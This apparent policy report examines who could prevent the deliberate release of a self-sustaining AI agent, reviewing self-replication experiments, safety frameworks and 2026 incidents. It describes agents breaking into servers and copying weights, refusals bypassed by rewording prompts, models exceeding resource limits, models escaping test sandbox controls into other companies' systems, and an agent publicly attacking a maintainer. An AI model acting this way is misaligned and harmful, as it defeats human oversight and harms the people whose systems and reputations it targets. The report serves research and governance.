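# Who must prevent the deliberate release of an autonomous AI: developers' and deployers' duties

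## What is deliberate release, and who could prevent it?

Deliberate release means knowingly starting an artificial intelligence (AI) agent while giving up, or never keeping, the means to direct or stop it. The person releasing it may also tell the agent to sustain itself by earning money, paying for its own computing and copying itself to other machines. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call this "launch-and-detach" operation and consider it a near-term possibility. Most writing about AI beyond human control concerns systems that escape people who were trying to control them. With deliberate release, the practical question is which of the companies and people involved were responsible for preventing it.

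An agent is a model and an agent harness running together in a loop (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). A developer makes the model by training a program on large amounts of data. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. The weights are stored in a file, which does nothing on its own. The harness is software that gives the model a goal, connects it to tools such as a web browser or a payment account, stores its notes and calls it repeatedly until the work ends. The paper calls each running copy of an agent an "instance". One set of weights can drive thousands of instances, so stopping one leaves the rest running.

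In the AI industry, "release" can also mean publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, run and alter. The company permanently gives up control over who uses the model, because nobody can recall the copies, but publishing the weights does not itself start an agent. Deliberate release happens when somebody connects a model to a harness, starts the loop and gives up control of the running agent. This does not require published weights, since a paying customer can build an agent on a model that never leaves its developer's computers.

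### Escape, neglect and choice

An AI can end up running without human control because it escapes, because its overseers are careless, or because someone chooses to release it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the field led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides loss of control in a similar way. In "passive" loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems and stop checking them. In "active" loss of control, the system behaves in ways that undermine oversight, either unintentionally or because someone designed or instructed it to. Researchers have mostly studied the unintentional kind. The report briefly notes that one motivated person with a capable enough system might intentionally cede control by telling it to resist interference and ignore later requests. It found little work on safeguards against this, and little evidence of how many people would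 want to do it.

The 2025 report mentions three motives for deliberate release: a wish to cause harm, a wish to protect an AI system from outside interference, and the view of some AI researchers that humanity should give way to superior machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds emotional attachment, which might lead people to free a system for reasons they consider ethical. Qu and colleagues expect more ordinary motives, such as profit and open-ended experiment in the spirit of Bitcoin. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats deliberate release as a present concern and points to projects whose agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Many people with these motives would not see themselves as attackers, and some would never ask a model for anything harmful.

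Published definitions of loss of control tend to describe escape. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a system that diverges from authorized constraints until its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse "undesired and unintended outcomes". This does not fit the case of a man who tells an agent to run for as long as it can and then destroys his passwords, because he authorized no constraints for the agent to diverge from and he wanted the outcome.

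*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of definitions, and several have the same difficulty. One from the research organisation RAND requires human oversight to fail and the consequences to be unintended. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 fits somewhat better. Most of its alternative criteria require the AI to depart from what "human designers or operators" instructed or intended, and an obedient agent does not depart from its operator's instructions. But another criterion is subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, and an agent that follows an order to resist shutdown would seem to meet it. The phrase "designers or operators" also leaves open whose wishes count when the designer trained a model to accept shutdown and the operator orders it not to.

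Definitions that describe only the end state avoid the problem because they don't require that anyone be surprised. The 2026 safety report describes systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The European Union's Code of Practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

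The focus on escape also shapes what researchers measure. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 experimental studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They included only cases that no human intended, so their verdict doesn't indicate how likely someone is to release an agent on purpose. Stix and colleagues grade outcomes by severity and persistence, from "deviation" (minor and easy to contain) through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control (human extinction). The two triggers they consider are misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and malfunction. Neither includes a person's decision to release a system, although a scale of outcomes could in principle cover one. Their scale also has no obvious place for an agent that writes junk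 articles to pay its bills and that nobody can remove, since it would do little harm but last a long time.

### Whose control?

One problem is that these definitions treat control as something that humans in general have or lack. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to change those goals later. They hold that control is always relative to someone, so one party can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. On this account, the man with the destroyed passwords is in control on the day of the launch, because the agent does what he set it to do. He loses control on the day he changes his mind, and the other people affected by the agent never had a say.

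*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces an older legal distinction between loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and loss of general control, when no human can. Deliberate release is a voluntary surrender of local control. General control is also lost if no one else can switch the agent off.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence, and at each level fewer people can do so. At Level 1 the launcher supplies the accounts, the computing and the money, and can end everything by killing the process or revoking its credentials. At Level 2 the agent holds its own funds and covers its own costs:

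$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, and $C_{\text{op}}$ is what it spends in that period on model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Cutting off the launcher's money no longer matters, but the agent still depends on a particular host, which can shut it down. At Level 3 the agent can set up working copies of itself elsewhere, and the lineage survives as long as

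$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

that is, as long as new copies appear faster than others remove them. No single host can then finish the job. A Level 4 agent also rewrites its own code and tactics as platforms respond to it.

Someone can release an agent at any of these levels. A person who throws away the credentials of a Level 2 agent has released it, even though one alert hosting company could still shut it down the same day. Release can also be partial. Qu and colleagues describe a setup where the agent and its copies share a wallet with the launcher, who can stop them by withdrawing the funds. A launcher who keeps that power has not fully released the agent, though outsiders might struggle to tell. At the other extreme, *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate and seal their own cryptographic keys inside protected hardware, so that not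 even the deployer can extract the keys or inspect what the agents are doing.

### The chain of actors

Several companies and people are usually involved between the training of a model and the running of an agent. The lawyers Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that none of them has a complete picture. Developers know about limitations and failure modes in their models but not how people will use them. Users know what they intend to do but may not know about faults that others found earlier in the supply chain. Reed and colleagues had in mind banks and online platforms that want their AI to behave well. This division of knowledge is worse in a deliberate release, because the person who knows the plan is the one carrying it out.

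The developer, the company or group that trains the model, can act earliest. It can test whether the model can copy itself or earn money, train it to refuse such tasks, or keep it in-house. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks are easier to deal with in the model than in each product built on it. If the developer also runs the model for customers, it can still act after launch, because every step the agent takes requires another call to the developer's computers.

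The publisher of weights is often the developer, but other firms also alter open models and publish the results. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that one company may fill several roles at once, for instance by building models and running a platform that distributes them. A publisher knows what it is putting out and can test it first, but its power to prevent a release mostly ends with the upload. Taking the file down later stops new downloads from that site but doesn't remove copies already made.

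The maker of the harness knows what the software lets an agent do without asking, such as spend money, rent servers or run for weeks. The maker can build in spending caps, requests for approval or an expiry date. These safeguards help against carelessness, but if the harness is open-source, they are weak against someone determined to release an agent, because that person can delete them.

The deployer is whoever puts the AI system to use, which in a deliberate release is the launcher. (Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for the firm that adapts a model, and call whoever then puts it to work the "user".) The deployer knows the most and can prevent the release most easily, by not launching the system. While the deployer still has the passwords, they can also reverse the release.

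The last actor is the host, a company whose computers, model library or network the agent depends on. A host sees accounts, payments and traffic, but usually doesn't know what a given program is for. It can rarely prevent a launch, but it may be the only actor left that can stop the agent afterward. Protected hardware makes even this harder, because the host cannot see inside it.

### Three test cases

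Suppose that in each of the following cases the launcher tells the agent to keep running, support itself by selling freelance work, set up copies of itself on other machines, and take no further orders from anyone, including the launcher. The launcher does not ask the agent to commit a crime. After giving these instructions, the launcher destroys the passwords.

In the hosted case, a customer opens an account with a company that sells access to its model. She installs a harness on a server rented from another firm, gives the agent a cryptocurrency wallet with a few hundred dollars in it, and leaves it to run on its own. The weights stay on the model company's machines, so copying the agent means copying only the harness, its notes and its keys, which are small and easy to move. The model company receives and logs every request. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement,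 in which the harness and tools run on the operator's own infrastructure, where the company can't see them. The company can close the account, which stops the agent unless it can open another account or switch to a different model.

Suppose a man downloads an open-weights model from a public library, retrains it on his own hardware until it no longer refuses anything, and installs it with a harness on rented servers. He has no account with the developer, so the developer doesn't find out and has no access to revoke. The Singapore Consensus puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and finds that developers cannot safeguard them effectively against misuse. Copies are bulkier in this case because each must carry the weights or download them again. A specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expects that moving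 hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. The firms renting out the servers can still act if they notice.

In the **developer case**, the launch comes from inside the company that trained the model. Either management approves it as an experiment or a product, or an engineer with access to the weights does it alone and in secret. The model may be more capable than any on sale, because leading companies have internal systems stronger than their public ones, according to the 2026 safety report. It may also lack the refusals and account checks that customers face. The company can guard against the engineer by controlling access and monitoring its staff. If management approves the launch, the same firm is the developer, the deployer and perhaps the host, so any check has to come from outside.

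### Duties, promises and safeguards

A duty to prevent these launches applies before they happen. It requires someone to act, for example by testing a model or watching for certain uses, and that person can breach it even if no harm follows. Liability begins with an injury, after which a court decides who pays. The prospect of paying makes companies careful, and Reed and colleagues note that responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on what the defendant could foresee and what precautions it took. But liability is a poor substitute for prevention here, because the launcher may be impossible to find or unable to pay, and a judgment does not switch the agent off. The 2026 safety report adds that harms from AI can be hard to trace to particular design choices when responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users.

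A voluntary commitment also differs from a legal obligation. Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The company can rewrite this policy unless a law makes it binding. A legal obligation holds even if the company stops agreeing with it, and an authority can enforce it. Commitments and obligations both now exist for loss of control in general. Stix and colleagues note that some companies have promised to assess whether their models could undermine human control. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers are to identify, respond to and report.

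Such duties call for two kinds of measures. One kind is misuse safeguards, such as refusals, account checks and bans, which guard against users with harmful aims. These safeguards depend on recognising a dangerous person or request.

An autonomy safeguard is a measure meant to keep a system under human control when the system itself might act outside that control. One example is training the system to accept shutdown. Another is containment. One company framework examined in *The Law of Stop* (2026) relies on containers and restricted permissions to block the channels through which a misaligned model could cause harm.

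Deliberate release is hard for both developers and deployers to prevent, because the request may not look dangerous and the person who sets the agent's permissions wants them as wide as possible.

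## Can someone release a self-sustaining AI today, and has anyone tried?

Anyone who can rent a server and download a model can start an agent today and throw away the passwords. How long the agent would last is much less certain. To last for months, it would need money or computers, working copies of itself, and a way to withstand attempts to shut it down.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, named this prospect "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. The threat depends on several steps, any of which could fail. RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides replication into four steps: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights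 out of its developer's systems, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping them running for long periods.

This sequence is shorter when a human releases the agent deliberately. That person can download the weights or pay for access to a model hosted by its developer, so the agent doesn't have to steal any weights. The person can also order the agent to replicate, in which case it needs only the ability to do so. Air and colleagues point out that a system acting on its own initiative would first have to take or recreate its weights, and that the UK institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

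### What earlier tests measured

RepliBench tests the abilities separately. Black and colleagues ran five leading models on 86 tasks and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten tries at each. They also cite the institute's later figures, which show measured replication ability rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Scores on separate tasks are a poor guide to whether a model can complete the whole sequence, because the chance of failure grows with each stage. An agent that got through each of four stages 60% of the time, with independent failures, would get through all four about 13% of the time.

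In a 2025 study summarised by Air and colleagues, Pan and colleagues tested the copying stage by itself. They gave an agent built on a small open model, Qwen2.5-32B, direct access to a second machine, and it set up a working copy in 70% of attempts. This test is closer than the hacking experiments that followed to what a law-abiding launcher would ask an agent to do, since an agent that rents a server gets direct access to it. The result looks weaker than those of the later experiments because the agent did not have to break in anywhere.

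Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, measured models' inclination to replicate rather than their ability. They put 21 models in charge of an online service on a cluster of computers, gave them authority to start more copies of the service, and never told them to replicate. Over half showed a marked tendency to replicate without control when the service came under pressure. Inclination was quite separate from ability. In a task with surging demand, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated successfully in all ten trials, but the Qwen model made more copies than the task needed every time, while the Claude model never did.

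Zhang and colleagues also tried forbidding the agents to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then replicated in 20% of trials, down from 90%, while Qwen3-32b with its reasoning mode off fell only from 100% to 90%. Copying took one standard administrative command on machines the agent already controlled, so the study has little bearing on whether an agent could spread to new ones. It suggests that someone who launches an agent could end up with more copies than they wanted, even if they told it to limit its use of resources.

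### The Palisade experiment

Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, published their study in May 2026. As far as they know, it was the first to combine a break-in with a complete copy of the model in one continuous run. They set up two isolated environments on a server with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most large AI models run. One held the agent, and the other ran a small web application with a deliberate security flaw.

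The researchers told the agent in a single prompt to break into the second environment, obtain its login details and install a full working copy there (the weights, the software that runs them and the harness). No human helped after that. For the open models, the agent that broke in handed the copying to a second agent, because one long session would have exceeded the amount of text the model can handle at once. The researchers used general-purpose harnesses with the approval steps switched off. They tried 22 versions of the prompt and ran more than 1,000 experiments. They counted a copy as successful if the newly installed model answered requests.

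Claude and GPT models needed a different arrangement because they cannot reach their own weights. Those agents ran through paid access and installed an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on the target instead. Results against the first target were as follows, with refusals counted as failures in the last column:

| Model doing the work | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
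|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
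| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6's 81% measures how well a hosted model can install someone else's open model, in this case Qwen, on a computer it has broken into. This is not self-replication in the strict sense, because the new machine doesn't run Claude. It might still be enough for a person planning a release. An agent could start on a paid account and leave behind copies that run on open weights, and closing the account would then stop only the original.

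Breaking in was usually easier than copying the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, but only 9 of those runs produced a working copy. In half of the 30, it never started the second agent. Runs that failed after that point typically did so because a transfer timed out or the session grew too long, which Air and colleagues do not regard as limits on the model's ability. Earlier Claude models had similar trouble. Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 runs but copied the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 copied them in most runs, but the installed model answered requests in only 6. The jump to 29 with Opus 4.6 came within nine months of Opus 4's release, and almost all of the improvement was in copying.

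Refusals were erratic. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time at the first target, never at the second and 78% of the time at the third. Air and colleagues found that describing the task differently could get past refusals. If the weights are open, the person launching the model can also retrain it to remove them. Even without retraining, that person can keep trying, so a refusal rate that would be reassuring in a chatbot does little to prevent a release. If Qwen3.6-27B succeeds in 27% of all runs, and each run is independent, ten tries give about a 96% chance of at least one working copy.

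Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the isolated setup, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs on the second step and 6% of non-refusing runs on the third. They also rented four machines from cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one prompt. The agent broke into the second machine, copied itself there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each break-in required finding a different kind of flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

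This run shows that such a chain can happen, but not how often. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded at making a single copy 33% of the time, so if the steps were independent, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

The hardware is cheap by the standards of AI research. According to Air and colleagues, renting the single A100 chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, and renting the two H100s that run the larger Qwen model costs $5 to $8. They say both smaller Qwen3.6 models should also fit on high-end consumer hardware.

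The targets were much easier than real ones. Each application had one simple flaw and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally use. Each also stored login details where real websites rarely keep them, and the prompt gave the agent the target's address. Every target had suitable GPUs and enough disk space for the model's weights, which took up about 119 gigabytes for the largest model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and easy enough to break into, but they did not test this. However, they also didn't retrain any model for the task or tune the harnesses, so a determined launcher might do better.

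### Finding somewhere to run

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) partly tested the missing step. They built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from computer to computer, around an open model small enough to run on one GPU. They released it into an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, with weaknesses common in real companies. The worm had to work out for itself which machines were vulnerable and how. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to a model on a machine with a GPU.

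Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20, about 62% of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. The worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. This is stronger evidence of spread than copying along a chain of machines laid out in advance. But the network was small, and the researchers had planted the weaknesses.

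Guan and colleagues credit much of the result to their harness, which gave the model technical information that small models tend to lack. They have withheld the harness's details. Earlier evaluators had judged models of this size too weak to self-replicate, but Guan and colleagues suspect that those evaluators gave the models too little help. If that is right, a developer that tests a model with a basic harness before publishing the weights could judge it safe, and someone else could later write a better harness for it.

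Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, investigated whether a replicating agent needs expensive chips by looking at smart ovens, Android TV boxes and similar devices. According to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026), the team bought 15 off-brand TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's open Gemma4-26B model across them. The model ran, but produced less than half a token (a word or piece of a word) per second. The researchers did this part themselves, to show that the hardware could run the model.

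In separate tests where they left the work to AI, a model with 9 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2, a larger open model, and stronger models can carry out replication from start to finish in a simplified setting where the researchers had made the hacking step easy. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), GLM-5.2 took over all eight machines on an isolated network in four runs out of five, and seven in the other. It installed a separate model of 8 billion parameters on them, so this too was a strong model spreading a weaker one. Passing notes on past errors from one generation to the next raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%.

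Models small enough for such devices still make mistakes when they attempt the whole sequence. In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman predicted that models of up to 30 billion parameters, if they kept improving at their historical rate, would match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of the year. Even then, they expect such a population to take days to double. Stanciuc reports that a network the size of Kimwolf, which infected over two million devices, would provide only about as much computing power as 40 H100s. This would be too little for anything ambitious, but an agent that only has to keep itself running would not need much.

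### Paying its way and staying alive

None of the agents in these experiments had to pay for computing, because they either started with access to the computers they needed or took over machines that, within the test, belonged to someone else. Guan and colleagues note that stolen computing reduces the attacker's cost of each new infection to zero.

An agent that obeys the law has to rent its computing power. At the prices Air and colleagues give, running one A100 all month costs roughly $730 to $1,460, before any spending on servers, fees or failed jobs, and each extra copy of the agent adds the same amount. An agent may well be able to earn that by freelancing, but an experiment on breaking into computers can't show that. An agent that uses a hosted model pays for each call to the model instead of renting a chip.

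*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research organisation, describes an accident at Anthropic in 2026. During a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software library, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to get funds for a phone number and failed, then found a free email provider and completed the registration. This is a small piece of evidence, from one model on one occasion with no instruction to earn a living, but it suggests that a lack of money may be less of an obstacle than it looks where free services will do.

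There is also little evidence on whether copies would survive. Palisade's targets had no defenders, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. Air and colleagues list signs that a defender could look for, including large file transfers, unusual GPU activity and scanning of the network. They add that defenders might miss these signs because companies that work with AI move large models around all the time, and because the agents in their tests varied both how they transferred the weights and how they set up each copy. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a 2024 figure they cite from the security firm Mandiant puts the median time for a company to detect an intrusion at ten days. At the pace of the four-machine chain, an agent could make more than 250 copies in succession in ten days, if it could find that many suitable machines.

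That comparison probably overstates the agent's chances, because the Mandiant figure covers intrusions in general, and human intruders who want to stay hidden don't usually move a hundred gigabytes at a time. Large transfers between household devices would be even easier to spot. Stanciuc reports the Anthropic team's view that internet providers could notice large files passing between devices that do not normally communicate, and could quarantine the customers affected. But Anthropic does not assume that defenders would win. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes its advice to make systems harder to infect but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

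Copying is the part of METR's threat model with the most evidence, and there is now some evidence for spreading to machines that the agent finds for itself. Steady income and survival against people trying to remove the agent remain largely untested. But a released agent doesn't need to succeed at every step. If someone pays for a year of server time in advance, the agent will run for that year unless the host intervenes, even if it never earns money or copies itself.

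### Attempts outside the laboratory

People are already building AI agents meant to support themselves, such as the cryptocurrency-earning agents mentioned in the Singapore Consensus. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the builders could still stop these agents.

The same uncertainty surrounds an agent that appeared on the software-sharing site GitHub in February 2026. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) reconstructs how it ran on OpenClaw, a popular agent platform, under the account name crabby-rathbun. On 9 February it submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program, and two days later it submitted another to SymPy, an algebra program. No human had vouched for either change. The matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the first on 11 February because the project does not accept contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then wrote and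 circulated a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of insecurity.

SymPy had no rule for this case, because its policy covered people who use AI tools and assumed that a human was responsible for each contribution. One person wrote on the project's mailing list that here "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Somebody had started the agent and may have been able to stop it at any time. This made no practical difference to Shambaugh, who could reject the code but had nobody to complain to about the post. Replication tests don't measure this kind of harm, which required no stolen computers or copies of the agent, only an account and permission to act without asking.

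OpenClaw agents are common. Manita and Amari cite a count by the firm SecurityScorecard of more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. Most owners have presumably kept the passwords, but someone who wanted to release an agent would not have to build anything unusual, and the released agent would look much like the others.

### The July 2026 incident

The best-known case of an AI system acting outside its limits in 2026 began in an internal test, not a release. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. IST reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction lists about 17,600 actions over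 four and a half days. During that time, the agent used public file-sharing services to keep track of its work because the environments it ran in were temporary.

OpenAI's technical report describes the models' actions as "unintended" and as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the tests. Earlier OpenAI models had given up at the same barrier, according to IST. Nobody told these models to leave, to stay alive or to resist shutdown. OpenAI kept possession of the model throughout. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. If someone deliberately released an AI using downloaded weights, no company could do the same.

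The incident is still relevant to deliberate release because it shows what current models can do. These systems kept up an intrusion against real companies for days, whereas Palisade's agents faced practice targets with one flaw each. IST also reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude Mythos 5 agent invented online identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Inventing identities and pressuring people would help a released agent open accounts and deal with suspicious hosts, and whoever launched it could directly ask it to do both.

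IST found three conditions common to the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. In the laboratories, these were gaps in a controlled test. Someone who runs an open model on a rented server has no company filter and nobody monitoring the agent unless they choose to do it themselves, and they give the agent internet access because it can't earn money without it.

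## Do AI companies' safety frameworks cover a release that a human chooses?

In 2023 Anthropic promised stricter safeguards as soon as one of its models showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. OpenAI's first frontier safety framework tracked the same ability as part of a broader category called model autonomy. Under Anthropic's current framework, the ability to self-replicate no longer triggers any requirement on its own, and OpenAI now promises only to study it. These changes directly affect deliberate release, because replication was the one threshold that described what a released agent needs to be able to do.

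### Anthropic's replication threshold

Anthropic (2023) based its first Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a level of ability with the precautions required at that level. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if it made a deliberate catastrophe, such as a biological attack, substantially more likely, or if it passed a test of "autonomous replication in the lab". Anthropic would pause training if a model reached ASL-3 before the precautions were ready.

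Anthropic set the bar low on purpose. The test was a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold by passing half the tasks. If a model has a chance $p$ of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing a task is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which reaches one half when $p$ is just under 7%. A model that failed more than nine times out of ten could therefore trigger ASL-3. Anthropic's reasoning was that a model that succeeds occasionally can probably be made to succeed often. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet did at least this well on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tasks, so the original rule might have caught it, although the institute used different tasks.

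Anthropic's 2023 policy suited the threat of deliberate release in one important way. The company measured what a model could do even if it would refuse, because anyone with the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost, as someone planning a release would. Anthropic also considered the possibility that a "malicious or careless actor" would steal an ASL-3 model and run it. It saw a small risk that the model could survive and spread if later techniques made it more capable than the tests had suggested.

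However, the policy divided catastrophic risk into two sources, and the launcher in the three test cases fits neither. The first, misuse, meant intentionally using AI to cause large-scale harm. The second, autonomy and replication, meant systems that spread and might act against the wishes of their designers or users. A customer who tells an agent to keep running and sell freelance work does not want large-scale harm, and the agent does what she wants.

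The precautions followed the same division. At ASL-3, Anthropic would protect the weights against theft, have experts try to extract help with weapons and cyberattacks, and scan customers' use for attempts at catastrophic misuse. The same measures would apply even if a model had reached ASL-3 only because it could replicate and sustain itself, so Anthropic would be checking customers' use for catastrophic misuse rather than for replication.

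Anthropic also sketched a possible ASL-4 model, which could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it dropped the general promise to define each level in advance, and it has never set a separate threshold for real-world replication.

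### From threshold to checkpoint to nothing

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require those safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it now believed that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

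By then, Anthropic had already replaced the autonomy tasks listed in the original test with others it considered better, as it disclosed in a review of the policy's first year. It did not amend the policy, although one reading of the policy required it to, and it judged the risk minimal. The list was only a placeholder, but the episode shows how much a voluntary threshold depends on the company that sets it, runs the test and decides whether the result counts.

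The checkpoint then became less closely tied to replication. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined it as the ability to perform a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. The policy mentioned autonomous replication only in brackets, as an example of another capability that might deserve similar attention. When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have roughly met its ASL-3 standard for protecting weights, publish an update and start testing for further risks. Software engineering skill is a reasonable proxy for the ability to set up copies on new machines, but a poor one for the ability to find paid work or persuade a hosting company to leave an account open.

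In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a complete rewrite. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that under earlier versions the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic expects to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

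This argument has some force for deliberate release, because a launcher turned away by one company can go to another or download open weights. But it is weaker for agents that run on a company's hosted model than for the general pace of AI development. When a customer releases an agent that runs on Claude, Anthropic can cut the agent off without any competitor's agreement.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

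- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons,
- replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones,
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings,
- automating research in important fields, starting with AI itself.

None of them is about replication. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 don't mention removing a replication checkpoint, so it must have been removed in the February rewrite.

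The threshold for high-stakes settings comes closest to covering a release that a human chooses. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has broad access to sensitive assets, if it could plausibly commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The definition includes systems directed toward sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently", so Anthropic did consider a person giving the order. In the near term, though, the company has in mind systems inside major AI developers that could interfere with the training of their successors. An agent that sells translations from a rented server does not hold a sensitive position like this.

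Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as its first autonomy threat. It separately argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. As worded, that claim concerns people who would give a model bad goals on purpose. Deliberate release doesn't require bad goals, since a person can set an ordinary, well-behaved model running and walk away.

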